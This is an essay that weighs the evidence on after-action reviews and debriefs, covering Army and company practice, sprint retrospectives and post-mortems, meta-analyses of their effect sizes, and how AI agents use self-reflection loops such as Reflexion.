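Steve Danckert, the manager responsible for opening 16 warehouses for Geerlings & Wade, noticed that a series of separate projects could serve as repeated attempts at the same task. He told his team to think of the job as opening one warehouse 16 times. According to The Systems Thinker's *Emergent Learning in Action*, the first opening, in Texas, took six weeks, and the second, in North Carolina, took two after an AAR. The review explains only part of the improvement, since a second attempt usually goes faster anyway and the North Carolina site may have been easier.

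### Linking a review before the action to one after it

Darling and colleagues took their model from the Army's standing opposing force in California. Its 2,500 soldiers fight a visiting brigade of more than 4,000 every month and nearly always win. Their reviews are part of a cycle:

1. The commander writes an order that gives the task, its purpose, his intent and the result he wants.
2. Each subordinate leader explains the mission back to him.
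3. The leaders rehearse on a scale model of the ground. They walk to where they expect to be in each phase, say what they will do there and why, and discuss what the enemy might try.
4. After each important phase, every unit holds a review, which may last only ten minutes.
5. The senior commander picks the two or three lessons most likely to matter in the next battle, and the units meet at once to plan how to use them.

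The rehearsal matters because explaining an order back is a weak test of understanding, as the battalion experiment showed. Asking a leader what he would do if the enemy came by another route shows more of what he has understood.

In one battle, the opposing force was guarding a cave full of munitions when enemy infantry broke through, because its scouts had been slow to report a change of route. The unit's leaders thought it was not enough to conclude that they should find and attack infantry before they left their trucks. Scouts still had to work out where to watch from, and staff had to learn how to direct artillery at a moving target in the dark. The unit then had to test whether finding the infantry sooner made any difference to the mission. It considers a lesson learned only once soldiers have changed their behavior and seen that the change works.

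For companies, Darling and colleagues recommend a simpler before-action review, in which the team answers four questions:

- What results do we intend, and how will we measure them?
- What difficulties can we expect?
- What have we or others learned from similar situations?
- What will make us succeed this time?

Suppose the wine company's team meets before opening its third warehouse. It expects to need 10 days and thinks the permit will take longest. The permit comes on time, but the shelving arrives late and the opening takes 14 days. Because the team wrote down its expectations, nobody can claim afterwards to have seen the shelving problem coming. The third question also gives the team a set time to look up what went wrong in Texas.

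The opposing force's victories are weak evidence for all this, because it fights on its own ground and gets far more practice than its visitors. Moore is also one of its former commanders. Darling and colleagues make a better argument by pointing to a National Guard unit that took over the role, adopted the same reviews, and prepared visiting brigades to the Army's satisfaction. But that unit had already fought beside the regular one for ten years.

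### What the consultants saw in companies

Darling and colleagues also examined reviews at more than a dozen companies, nonprofits and government agencies. At a large manufacturer, a team was reviewing a project that had failed for the third time. The team's leader had read the reports from the first two failures, and after several hours she realised that the team was rediscovering the same mistakes. At a telecom company, project managers held rigorous reviews and added a check for every problem they found. After several months, the checks were causing delays. A public agency sent its team leaders a questionnaire at the end of projects that had lasted years. Few replied, and those who did often gave only praise.

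These cases are believable, but the consultants chose them to illustrate an argument and did not count how many companies had similar trouble. ELInfonet's *A Better Approach to After-Action Reviews* (2023) still describes business reviews as too often a mere formality. None of these accounts gives the share of companies that tried the AAR and later gave it up.

### Reviewing only failures, or only at the end

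Darling and colleagues think that many companies treat the review as a post-mortem. The team meets after the project ends, when people have forgotten much of what happened. They defend themselves and move on, and the project has no next phase in which to apply a lesson.

The consultants' observations and what is known about memory support the claim that late reviews produce poor lessons. They give much less reason to think that reviewing only failures makes the practice die out. Hospital conferences mostly start from bad outcomes and have lasted for generations. Still, a team that never reviews its successes may change something that was working.

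### Reports that nobody uses

The Systems Thinker warns companies against holding reviews mainly to fill a database for other people. Team members who expect to learn nothing themselves are unlikely to continue the reviews.

The most detailed example comes from U.S. Air Force contracting officers, who buy goods and services for deployed forces. *Optimizing After Action Reports in Air Force Contracting* (Blakely, Reyes and Napier, 2024), a Naval Postgraduate School study, drew on 33 interviews. For these officers, an AAR is mainly a written report, and it is voluntary unless a command or unit requires it. Each organisation files its own reports. Officers and planners said earlier reports could have helped them prepare, but they had trouble finding recent, detailed ones or could not access another command's files. They relied instead on internet searches, binders left by their predecessors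 and conversations with the people they were replacing. A conversation may be a better source than a written report because the newcomer can ask what the other person meant.

These interviews are good evidence that reports went unused in one community, but not of how many. It is less certain that the proposed remedy works. Blakely and colleagues designed a standard template, revised it through six versions, and tried out AI summarising tools on invented reports, but they could not test the template with recently deployed officers. They also report feedback that applying old lessons had cut preparation for similar missions by up to 40 percent, though this is a best case from interviews rather than a measured average.

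A template makes reports easier to compare, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to write or read them. Blakely and colleagues therefore also recommend a central store, training and senior officers who champion the reports, and suggest exploring whether to make them compulsory. Tebbe had refused to make reviews compulsory at Shell because he thought it "would kill them here", but he was talking about discussions, which people can easily sit through without contributing. It makes more sense to require a short factual report than a frank conversation.

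### No owner for the change

A review can also end without anyone agreeing to do anything. In *How to carry out organisational debriefing for team learning*, Hebles, Yániz-Alvarez-de-Eulate and Villardón-Gallego observed 19 Chilean work teams, many of them in accounting or administration, as they discussed a recent problem such as a missed deadline. Postgraduate students with five hours of training in debriefing guided the sessions. Two observers rated each part of the meeting from 0 to 6. They based the planning score on whether the team had agreed on roles, prepared for what might go wrong and confirmed what each person would do. Only five teams averaged 5 or more on planning, and only two reached that level in every part of the meeting. That threshold was high and the observers' ratings agreed only moderately, but planning was evidently difficult even with someone guiding it.

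Facilitators may be able to help. *Team learning*, a later study by Hebles, Rossel and Yániz of 23 Chilean teams with 112 members, found that debriefs went better when the facilitator stated the purpose and the main problem, followed the phases of the debrief and drew everyone in. Good facilitators also balanced questions with persuasion, whereas the Army wants its facilitators to leave the conclusions to the participants. Some persuasion may be useful near the end, when a team has discussed the problem but still needs to settle who will do what. The researchers judged the debriefs by observing them, so the study does not show whether the teams kept their agreements.

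Research on how organisations learn from incidents gives more direct support. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which planned changes lapsed because people had no time, nobody was responsible for the change, or nobody felt any urgency. Those studies found that organisations often did not rank their planned actions, because every one seemed necessary, and did the quick ones first. Of the proposed reasons for fading, the lack of a responsible person has the best evidence, although it better explains why lessons go unused than why a company stops holding reviews.

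### No next occasion, and fear

Garvin argues that people will regard reviews as an interesting diversion unless they hold them routinely. The Systems Thinker advises companies to commit to at least four or five linked sessions before judging the practice. This emphasis on repetition is plausible, and it fits the wine company and the opposing force, but both are success stories that advocates selected. The manufacturer whose project failed three times had further chances to use its lessons and did not take them, so repetition alone is not enough.

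There is good evidence that fear keeps people silent. It is unclear whether fear also makes companies abandon reviews, because a frightened team may keep holding them for years without saying anything useful. Darling and colleagues found that when people in corporate reviews spoke of "accountability", they generally meant blame. The Army officers Garvin interviewed described pressure to be open. One said that hiding a fact in a review had recently become "death to your career". That threat works only if senior officers find out what happened and want to hear it.

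### The sprint retrospective

Many software teams have kept a version of the review going through Scrum. In this method, a team works in fixed periods called sprints, often two weeks long, and ends each one with a retrospective. The team gathers facts and impressions about the sprint, looks for patterns and decides what to change in the next one.

Milani, Storey and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Retrospective Meeting Practices and the Use of Data in Agile Teams*, surveyed 19 teams. Sixteen held a retrospective every two weeks, usually for an hour. Fifteen considered the meetings important or very important for how the team worked together, but only nine said the same about the work itself. One respondent called the team's current retrospectives "a waste of time". Six teams explicitly reported bringing objective data, such as how much work they had finished, but most preferred to talk about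 what people felt had gone well or badly.

A company that sells software for measuring engineering teams recruited the survey's respondents from its clients, and about four in five of those it contacted did not reply. Teams that had given up retrospectives had little reason to answer, so the survey cannot show how often teams keep holding them.

The retrospective most likely survived because Scrum includes one in every sprint, so nobody has to decide whether an event deserves one. The same people start the next sprint soon afterwards, so they can try a change at once and drop it two weeks later if it fails. One team in the survey also gave its members ownership of the changes by splitting into random groups of three to five for the meeting. Each group carried out its own decisions without asking managers for permission.

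This works less well for problems that a team cannot fix alone. *Learning in the Large* (Dingsøyr, Mikalsen and colleagues, 2018) found 109 issues but only 36 action items in the retrospective reports of one large project. Most of the issues concerned learning within a single team, although a project of that size also has problems between teams.

Routine can also make the meetings stale. Matthies and Dobrigkeit (2019), in *Towards Empirically Validated Remedies for Scrum Retrospective Headaches*, studied 11 activities meant to solve common problems with retrospectives and found that they helped in most cases but also created new problems. A team may keep holding the meetings because its members enjoy each other's company, so the fact that the meetings continue doesn't show that the team's work is improving.

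### The blameless post-mortem

After a serious outage, many software companies write a post-mortem, a report on what happened, why, and what they will change. In a blameless post-mortem, the company promises not to punish the engineers involved, so that they will explain what they saw and why their actions seemed sensible. Engineers at Etsy and Google made the term popular in the 2010s.

Pope and Sillito followed what happened after such reports at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia. Its engineers published 477 incident reports between 2015 and 2024, with 1,362 proposed actions. Thirty percent of the actions had no link to a task or a change in the software, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone carried them out. Engineers completed most of the changes they planned. They gave these changes high priority, but the median one took more than twice as long as other changes, partly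 because these changes needed more investigation.

Wikimedia's record is much better than the consultants' stories would suggest. Its engineers have kept writing reports for over a decade, even though they write them only after failures. Several things could explain this. Outages are hard to ignore and leave logs. The report template has a place for actions, which engineers can put into the same system that tracks their other work. The engineers may also have to deal with the next outage themselves. Pope and Sillito did not test any of these explanations, or whether the promise not to blame anyone made a difference.

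An organisation can finish every action a review lists and still miss the larger lesson. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) describes a team that had analysed an outage triggered by a configuration change and written up the steps it would take. Engineers had fixed specific problems after earlier incidents, but configuration changes kept triggering new ones, to everyone's frustration. Each report started from one outage, so it naturally led to a fix for that outage. To find out why configuration changes were so risky, the team would have had to read several reports together. It could also have asked engineers to hold a short before-action review of any risky configuration change, to discuss what they expected to happen and what had gone wrong with similar changes.

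## How much debriefs improve performance

Single experiments have given very different estimates of how much debriefs improve performance, so researchers combine them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The main meta-analysis of debriefs, published in 2013, found an average improvement of about 25 percent. This figure, which later writers often repeat, does not mean that a team that starts debriefing should expect to get a quarter more done.

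### What "25 percent" means

Studies measure performance in different units, such as points, seconds or expert ratings, so researchers convert each result to an effect size before combining them. The usual effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary around the average.

Suppose trainers score tank crews out of 100 on an exercise. Crews that debriefed average 66.7, crews that did not average 60, and the standard deviation is 10 in both groups. Then:

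d = (66.7 − 60) / 10 = 0.67

These scores are invented, but 0.67 is the average effect in the 2013 review. If scores follow a bell curve, the normal distribution function Φ converts d to a percentile. Φ(0.67) is 0.75, so the average debriefed crew does better than 75 percent of the crews that did not debrief. The average crew that did not debrief does better than 50 percent of that same group, so the difference is 25 percentage points.

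The "25 percent" that the reviewers call an increase in performance is a rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile of the comparison group. This reading comes from their other results, which fit the same formula, Φ(d) − 0.5. For one group of studies they report a d of 1.20 and an increase of 38 percent, and Φ(1.20) is 0.885. For another they report 0.41 and 16 percent, and Φ(0.41) is 0.659.

The increase in output can be much smaller. The invented crews' average score rose by 11 percent. If their scores had varied less, with a standard deviation of 2, the same d of 0.67 would have raised the average from 60 to 61.3, a gain of about 2 percent. The formula also cannot give a result above 50, so a debrief that doubled everyone's output could not appear as a 100 percent improvement.

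Researchers have repeated the 25 percent figure without this explanation. Allen and colleagues write that well-conducted debriefs can improve team effectiveness by that amount, and Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2020), in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, describe a "25% performance improvement". Put more intuitively, if we picked one debriefed crew and one that wasn't debriefed at random, the debriefed crew would have the higher score about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if debriefing had no effect.

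### The 2013 review

The reviewers searched 1,561 references and kept 31 studies that measured performance and met their definition of a debrief. The studies contained 46 separate samples totaling 2,136 participants, some individuals and some whole teams. The average debrief took 18 minutes, and participants usually had about three. Twenty-eight of the samples were medical.

Three studies had much larger effects than the rest, so the reviewers also calculated their results without them.

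| Type of study | Samples | d | d without the three outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Team debriefs, team performance measured | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Team debriefs, individual performance measured | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With recordings or other multimedia aids | 33 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Without such aids | 6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
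| Simulated tasks | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Real tasks | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Separate comparison group | 17 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Same people before and after | 29 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Some rows do not add up to 46 because not every study described its debrief fully.

The outliers had effects of 2.83, 3.81 and 4.71. The middle one came from the 2008 Navy research on guided team self-correction. The largest came from a study that used simulation to teach a protocol for moving patients, so its participants may have improved mostly because they learned the protocol. The reviewers found nothing in the studies' methods that explained the large effects, so they kept all three in their main results.

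The lower figure, 0.54, is probably a better guide to what an ordinary debrief achieves. Without the outliers, results are also much more consistent across studies, and the reviewers estimate that the true effect in 80 percent of settings lies between 0.35 and 0.73. Applying the same calculation to all 46 samples gives a range of −0.11 to 1.45, which would include settings where debriefing does slight harm. The reviewers' description of the benefit as "quite robust" therefore applies mainly to the results without the outliers.

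The measured effect also depends on how performance is judged. Studies with subjective measures, such as ratings by experts or by the participants themselves, had an average effect of 1.07, while studies with objective measures, such as game scores or hospital records, averaged 0.58. Raters who know which teams debriefed may favour them. Some of the difference could be real, because ratings may also capture improvements in teamwork that a game score misses. For an organisation that cares about measurable results, the smaller number is the safer one to plan on.

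For comparison, *The Comparative Effectiveness of After-Action Reviews in Co-located and Distributed Team Training* (Jarrett, 2012) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which workplace training in general had effects of 0.60 to 0.63, depending on what the researchers measured. Debriefing therefore seems about as effective as other training. That is a good result for something that takes 18 minutes, although participants in these studies also had to do the task they discussed.

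### Matching the debrief to the measure

The reviewers concluded that a debrief works best when its participants, its aim and the measure of success are all at the same level. A team that wants to improve as a team should meet as a team, discuss how it works together, and look at the team's results. The reviewers' main evidence was that team debriefs had an effect size of 1.20 when researchers measured team performance, but only 0.41 when they measured individual performance.

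Two of the three outliers are in the first group. Without them, its average falls to 0.55 and the gap shrinks from 0.79 to 0.14. With eight samples in one group and six in the other, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. For debriefs with individuals, the effect was 0.71 when the goal was to improve the individual and 0.39 when it was to improve the team, but the second figure comes from two samples with 42 participants.

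The advice is still sensible. If the tank company spends its review on how two platoons coordinate, nobody should expect each gunner to shoot more accurately afterwards. But this is partly about measurement, because a researcher who tested only the gunners' shooting would miss the improvement in coordination, and the low score would not mean the review had gone badly.

*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2020) combined 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. It found only two features that consistently made after-action reviews more effective: aligning the review to either the team or the individual, and using an objective record of performance.

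Keiser and Arthur found an average effect of 0.79, which would put the average debriefed participant at the 79th percentile of the comparison group. They point out that this is higher than the 0.67 found in the 2013 review. But that review counted only performance, while theirs included several kinds of training outcome. Paul (2021), who summarised their work for child welfare agencies, lists task performance, knowledge, attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence, and processes such as communication. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that debriefs improve performance more than the 2013 review suggested.

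### Facilitators and structure

In the 2013 review, facilitated debriefs had three times the effect of the others, but only two samples, with 53 participants in total, had no facilitator, and the reviewers said this was too few to settle the matter. The evidence on structure was also limited, because only one study had an unstructured debrief. Debriefs with scripted questions did somewhat better than those with only set goals (0.69 against 0.54), but the difference almost disappears without the outliers (0.56 against 0.54).

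Keiser and Arthur analyzed more studies, and their results suggest that the benefit of a facilitator is much less general. Self-led team reviews were among the most effective when they focused on the team. Self-led reviews also worked especially well when participants had an objective record to work from. According to Paul's summary, reviews for individuals worked better when an expert in the subject led them.

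One possible reason is that team members each know something the others do not and can point out mistakes that a person working alone would not notice. Having no expert present may also help, because the team has to do its own thinking. At Fort Polk, Salter and Klein often saw experts do that thinking for the team. But moderator results like these compare different studies, and the teams that led their own reviews may have had easier tasks or better scripts. In the small randomised trial by Sohlin and colleagues, the pairs who debriefed themselves cut the time they took to reach critical actions by 145 seconds, against 100 seconds for the facilitated pairs. The uncertainty around the difference was so wide that either method could have been better by more than a minute and a half.

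Highly structured reviews were more effective than looser ones in the military, but Keiser and Arthur found little difference in healthcare. Paul tells child welfare agencies that structure is not important, but does not mention the military result. A manager in a field nobody has studied cannot tell from these results whether his organisation is more like the military or healthcare.

### Why the two reviews disagree about recordings

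In the 2013 review, debriefs with multimedia aids did about as well as those without, but Keiser and Arthur found that objective review media, such as a video of the event, consistently helped. This conflict makes it harder for an organisation to decide whether to buy cameras.

The 2013 reviewers had only six samples without aids, so they could easily have missed a difference. They also suggested that debriefs in research studies tend to be well designed and well led, and that a good facilitator may leave little for a video to add. Keiser and Arthur's findings fit this explanation. In their studies, self-led reviews with recordings worked particularly well, and Paul reports that recordings mattered less when an expert led an individual's review. Of the 36 samples in the 2013 review whose facilitation is known, 34 had a facilitator. If recordings mostly help people without an expert to tell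 them what happened, the 2013 review included very few people who would have benefited.

The reviews also examined different kinds of aids. The first included any computer or audio-video feedback, while the second looked specifically at objective media for reviewing performance. The second review also covered more kinds of outcome, so recordings may have improved something other than performance, such as participants' confidence in the feedback.

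Jarrett's experiment casts some doubt on whether recordings improve debriefs. Some of his teams discussed their performance from memory and others had video recordings to help them, and he found no significant difference between the two on any outcome. He wrote that research had consistently shown objective review systems to be of little or no benefit. Arthur, who supervised Jarrett's dissertation, later co-wrote the meta-analysis that came to the opposite conclusion. In a single experiment everyone does the same task, which makes the comparison more direct, but a meta-analysis covers many more situations. It seems most likely that recordings help in some situations and not others.

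*A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics* (Keiser and Arthur, 2022) examined features of the task as well as the training. This is useful because a crew facing an unfamiliar enemy and a nurse repeating a standard procedure have different things to learn from a review.

*A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser, 2024) covers 91 studies describing 113 AARs. In 92 percent of the AARs, participants used technology while performing the task, for instance in a simulator. Only 52 percent used it to give feedback on the task. Researchers have thus used technology more to create events for discussion than to help people discuss them, and Keiser found little guidance on how best to use it.

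### Reviewing successes as well as failures

Ellis and Davidi (2005) compared two kinds of review among soldiers doing a series of navigation exercises. After each day's training, some soldiers reviewed only their failures, and others reviewed their successes too. Those who reviewed both improved more.

Muñoz and colleagues describe two ideas from this work that may explain the result. In self-explanation, learners gather and analyse information about what they did and turn it into "if-then" rules. Data verification means revising a mental model until pieces of information that seemed to conflict fit together. A soldier who reached his checkpoint may assume he read the map correctly. If he has to explain his success, he may discover that he mistook one stream for another and was lucky that both led the same way. A review of failures alone would not uncover this mistake, because he reached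 the checkpoint.

This was a quasi-experiment, so the researchers did not fully control which soldiers were in which group, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The result still supports the Army's practice of asking what went well. It also suggests a possible weakness in hospital conferences and software post-mortems, which nearly always start with something that went wrong.

### Teams in different places

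Jarrett tested whether after-action reviews (AARs) are less effective for teams that cannot meet in one room. He assigned 492 undergraduates to 123 teams of four, which operated simulated tanks in a computer game. Some teams trained together and others trained in separate places. In each setting, some teams held no AAR, some held one from memory, and others used recordings.

Teams that held AARs performed better, had more confidence in their team and felt more united than those that did not. Teams whose members were in different places benefited about as much as those in the same room, and the two groups differed significantly only in how they reacted to the training. Jarrett concluded that organisations with scattered staff could save money by holding the reviews remotely.

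If the groups were of equal size, about 40 teams reviewed in each setting, enough to rule out a large disadvantage for separated teams but not a modest one. The students also had no rank, shared history or career at stake. A junior officer on a video call with his battalion commander may find it harder to interrupt than a student talking to three others, and this experiment could not show that.

### Whether the gains last

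A fire crew may need in March what it learned in a review the previous autumn. Most studies, however, test people immediately after training.

Muñoz and colleagues tested debriefs using Fire Escape, a computer game in which players escape a burning high-rise building. They randomly assigned Chilean students either to hold a ten-minute review after each practice session or to read unrelated literary passages and answer questions about them. In the reviews, pairs of students answered six questions, such as what they had intended, which actions had helped, and what they would do next time. About 12 weeks later, 84 of the 96 students returned to play four more sessions, with the game set in a hotel instead of an office.

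Students who had after-action reviews lost somewhat more of their skill over the break than the others and then recovered it somewhat faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Muñoz and colleagues concluded that the reviews did not prevent skill decay.

The experiment's figures suggest that it could not test very well whether the benefits of reviews last. In the last session before the first review, the students who were going to hold reviews already averaged 1,104 points, compared with 967 for the others (d = 0.25). By the last practice session, after three reviews, the averages were 1,407 and 1,293 (d = 0.21). The reviewed students had gained 303 points and the others 326, so the reviews had not noticeably improved performance, and there was no advantage that could have lasted or faded. If the researchers had measured only the last session, they might have credited the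 reviews with a small benefit that came entirely from the difference at the start.

It is less clear why the reviews did not help. After each session, students in both groups rated statements such as "I have a clear objective for the next session." Muñoz and colleagues admit that this may have led the comparison group to reflect on their performance too. The game also displayed each player's score immediately, and four rounds of practice may have been enough for most students to work out what they were doing wrong.

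Results were slightly better in a 2009 randomised trial of practising anaesthetists by Morgan and others, described by Muñoz and colleagues. Anaesthetists who debriefed after a simulated emergency scored 3.5 percent higher six to nine months later, while a comparison group did not change. The gain is small, but it followed only one practice session and an eighteen-minute debrief.

Another randomised trial, *Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning*, compared a computer debriefing with no debriefing after a screen-based simulation of reviving newborn babies. Participants who debriefed had better non-technical skills, such as teamwork, in the first session (p = 0.02). They also did better in a later session, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). The benefit may have faded, or the trial may have been too small to detect it.

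Muñoz and colleagues suggest asking participants to summarise the lessons at the end of each review and to recall them during the months when they do not use the skill. People remember material better if they practise recalling it, and a standard AAR does not include this practice. Writing lessons into standing procedures, as Army units do, is another remedy for forgetting.

### How far to trust the average

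In the 2013 review, 29 of the 46 samples had no separate comparison group. Researchers measured the same people before and after the debrief, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. In many of the studies with a comparison group, researchers did not assign people at random, so the teams that debriefed may already have been better led or more motivated.

The reviewers reply that studies of both types had similar effects. They would expect the two designs to give different results if practice or selection explained much of the benefit. This makes it unlikely that the whole effect is an illusion, but it is not conclusive. The two sets of studies also differed in their tasks and participants, and each design has its own bias. These different biases could have inflated both averages by a similar amount.

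Even in the well-controlled experiments, the comparison groups in the 2013 review had no treatment, so their members did not spend 18 minutes thinking about the task in some other way. These studies show that a debrief is better than nothing, but not whether a commander with a free half-hour would do better to hold one or to run the exercise again.

Publication bias is another concern. Researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no effect, which makes the average of published studies too high. The 2013 review included only two unpublished studies. The reviewers defended their result in three ways. A plot of effects against sample sizes did not show the gap that missing studies tend to leave. The two unpublished studies had a slightly larger average effect than the published ones (0.77 against 0.67). They also calculated how many missing studies with no effect it would take to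 pull the average down to a given level. The formula multiplies the number of samples by the average effect divided by that level, minus one:

46 × (0.67 / 0.20 − 1) = 108

For the true average to be as low as 0.20, 108 such studies would have to exist, which seems unlikely. But only 16 would be needed to lower it to 0.50, or between three and four if the outliers are excluded. The calculation therefore gives good reason to believe that debriefs help, but much less reason to believe that the effect is larger than 0.50. Two unpublished studies are also far too few to show that unpublished work has similar results.

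The Australian Catholic University gives the 2013 review a modest rating for quality in a guide for people who train health staff. It notes that the review combined randomised and non-randomised studies, and that their results varied a lot. The university still recommends debriefing, which is reasonable because it costs little.

The average is harder to apply to a workplace. Only six samples involved real tasks. Their effect of 0.56 was close to that of the simulations, which is encouraging, but most of the evidence comes from short tasks that people repeat soon afterwards under similar conditions. A company reviewing a lost contract, or a battalion whose next operation is in a different country, rarely gets such a second attempt. Few of the studies involved people with long experience of their task, who may already have learned the easy lessons. Such organisations would be safer treating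 0.54 as a result from good conditions and measuring their own performance before and after they introduce reviews, ideally starting with only some teams.

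## AI agents that reflect on their own attempts

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It can often repeat a failed task within minutes, whereas a company that loses a contract may wait a year for a similar one. Most agents rely on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and by default the model starts each task with no memory of the last one. Developers can get round this with a self-reflection loop, in which the model criticises its own attempt in writing and receives that text before the next attempt.

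### The Reflexion loop of 2023

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, set out the loop that many later systems build on. In outline:

```
memory = empty
repeat:
    trace     = attempt(task, memory)
    score     = evaluate(trace)
    if score is a pass: stop
    criticism = reflect(trace, score, memory)
    add criticism to memory, keeping only the last 1 to 3
```

The trace is the log of the agent's steps, tool calls and results. The evaluator can be a simple rule, a set of tests or another language model. The loop does not change the model itself, so everything the agent learns is in those few stored criticisms.

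In one simulated household, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, found the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, and then went to desk 2 to look for a lamp. There was none, but the agent twice tried to switch one on, and it failed the task. In its criticism of the attempt, it wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1 and succeeded.

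Shinn and colleagues present this as the agent correcting its plan, but on the second attempt it still picked up the mug before using the lamp, the order it had criticised. The log lists everything on desk 2, and no lamp is listed, so the agent's real mistake was what a fighter squadron would call an error of perception. The useful part of the criticism was the lamp's location, which would not help in another room. The agent did the right thing but explained it wrongly, like the three lucky company commanders in the battalion experiment.

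The original experiments mostly used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores are dated. Over 12 rounds, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks, while one that retried without any criticism stopped improving after six or seven. Accuracy rose from 80 to 91 percent on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, but fell from 80 to 77 percent on MBPP, a similar set. The agent wrote its own tests for these exercises, and about 16 percent of the MBPP programs that passed them were wrong, compared with about 1 percent for HumanEval, so it often stopped too early on MBPP. On a simulated shopping site, the agent showed no sign of improving, and the researchers ended the experiment after four rounds.

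They also tried removing parts of the loop on 50 hard exercises in Rust, another programming language:

| | Without written criticism | With written criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 60% correct | 52% correct |
| With tests | 60% correct | 68% correct |

Without tests, the agent could not tell whether a program worked, so it kept editing programs that were already correct. With tests but no criticism, it detected errors but failed to fix them. Each eight-point difference is only four exercises, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. But larger studies have also found that reflection can do harm when nothing outside the model checks the answer.

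### Correcting an answer without outside information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer questions, review their answers and try again. In one version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer.

| Percentage correct | First answer | Up to two reviews, with the answer key | Two reviews, without it |
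|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The answer key helped partly because it stopped the model from changing correct answers. Without it, GPT-3.5 often abandoned correct answers to the common-sense questions, perhaps because the wrong options also looked relevant and the request for a review implied a mistake. Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods whose gains depended on an answer key. This is fair for its question-answering results but not for its programming results, where the agent had only tests it had written itself.

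Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five of them review their own answers without outside help. The review removed about two-thirds of the errors, on average, on a type of logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On a difficult multiple-choice reasoning test, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75 percent of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong, so its score fell slightly. Gemini Pro gained about one point on an expert-level exam, where it corrected 10.6 percent of its answers and made 9.3 percent wrong.

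The "cannot" in the 2023 title is therefore too strong today. A model can correct itself when the question includes something to check an answer against, but otherwise its revised answer is often little better than its first.

More capable models do not necessarily gain more from a review. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length before answering gained little from extra, time-consuming rounds of correction. They may already do much of the checking in their first answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models could recover from errors researchers had planted in their reasoning, although a planted error may be easier to spot than one the model made itself. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study in which stronger models corrected a smaller share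 of their own errors than weaker ones, because the errors they still made were more fundamental.

A second model helps only if it contributes something new. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate mathematics problems over two rounds. The debates used nine responses per problem and got 83.0 percent right, while taking the most common of nine separate answers got 88.2 percent right.

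### Lessons that last beyond one task

Reflexion's criticisms helped the agent retry the same task. More recent systems collect lessons from many traces and use them on new tasks.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three roles. One attempts tasks, another draws lessons from records of those attempts, and a third adds the lessons to a "playbook" as separate entries, each with a count of how often it helped or misled. On AppWorld, a test in which an agent writes code to operate simulated email, payment and shopping apps, the average score rose from 42.4 to 59.4 percent when the second role could see the correct solutions, and to 57.2 percent when it could see only what happened when the code ran.

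The method was less reliable when the agent had no code to run. On a task that involved labelling terms in financial documents, where the agent learned as it worked, its accuracy rose from 70.7 to 76.7 percent when it had the correct answers and fell from 70.7 to 67.3 percent when it didn't. On another financial test it improved even without the answers, so lessons drawn without outside information are not always harmful.

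In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the model judged its own success and stored lessons from its attempts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, these lessons raised the success rate on a set of web-browsing tasks from 40.5 to 48.8 percent. The judge was right only 72.7 percent of the time on the shopping tasks, but results were similar when the researchers simulated judges that were right 70 to 90 percent of the time. A lesson such as "use the site's search filters" can be sound even if the judge was wrong about the attempt it came from. On the shopping tasks, the success rate was 46.5 percent with lessons from successes alone and 49.7 percent when lessons from failures were added. The soldiers in the navigation experiment also learned more from reviewing both successes and failures.

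It makes sense for a human review to pick the two or three most important lessons, because people cannot keep 200 in mind, but a capable model can use many more. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM that draws one to three lessons from each trace and merges near-duplicates into guidelines. On AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8 percent of tasks without memory, 82.7 percent with a list of 12 rules, and 89.3 percent with all 191 guidelines. Most of the 191 were each based on a single lesson, the kind that a summary would leave out. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, completed 39.9 percent of tasks without memory, 51.2 percent with all of its guidelines, and 55.4 percent with about 29 chosen for each task.

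The system got the pass or fail result of each attempt from the benchmark, so these agents did not grade themselves. The scores also vary by chance. When the researchers ran the same setup twice, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. They now treat a score difference of fewer than about five tasks as noise.

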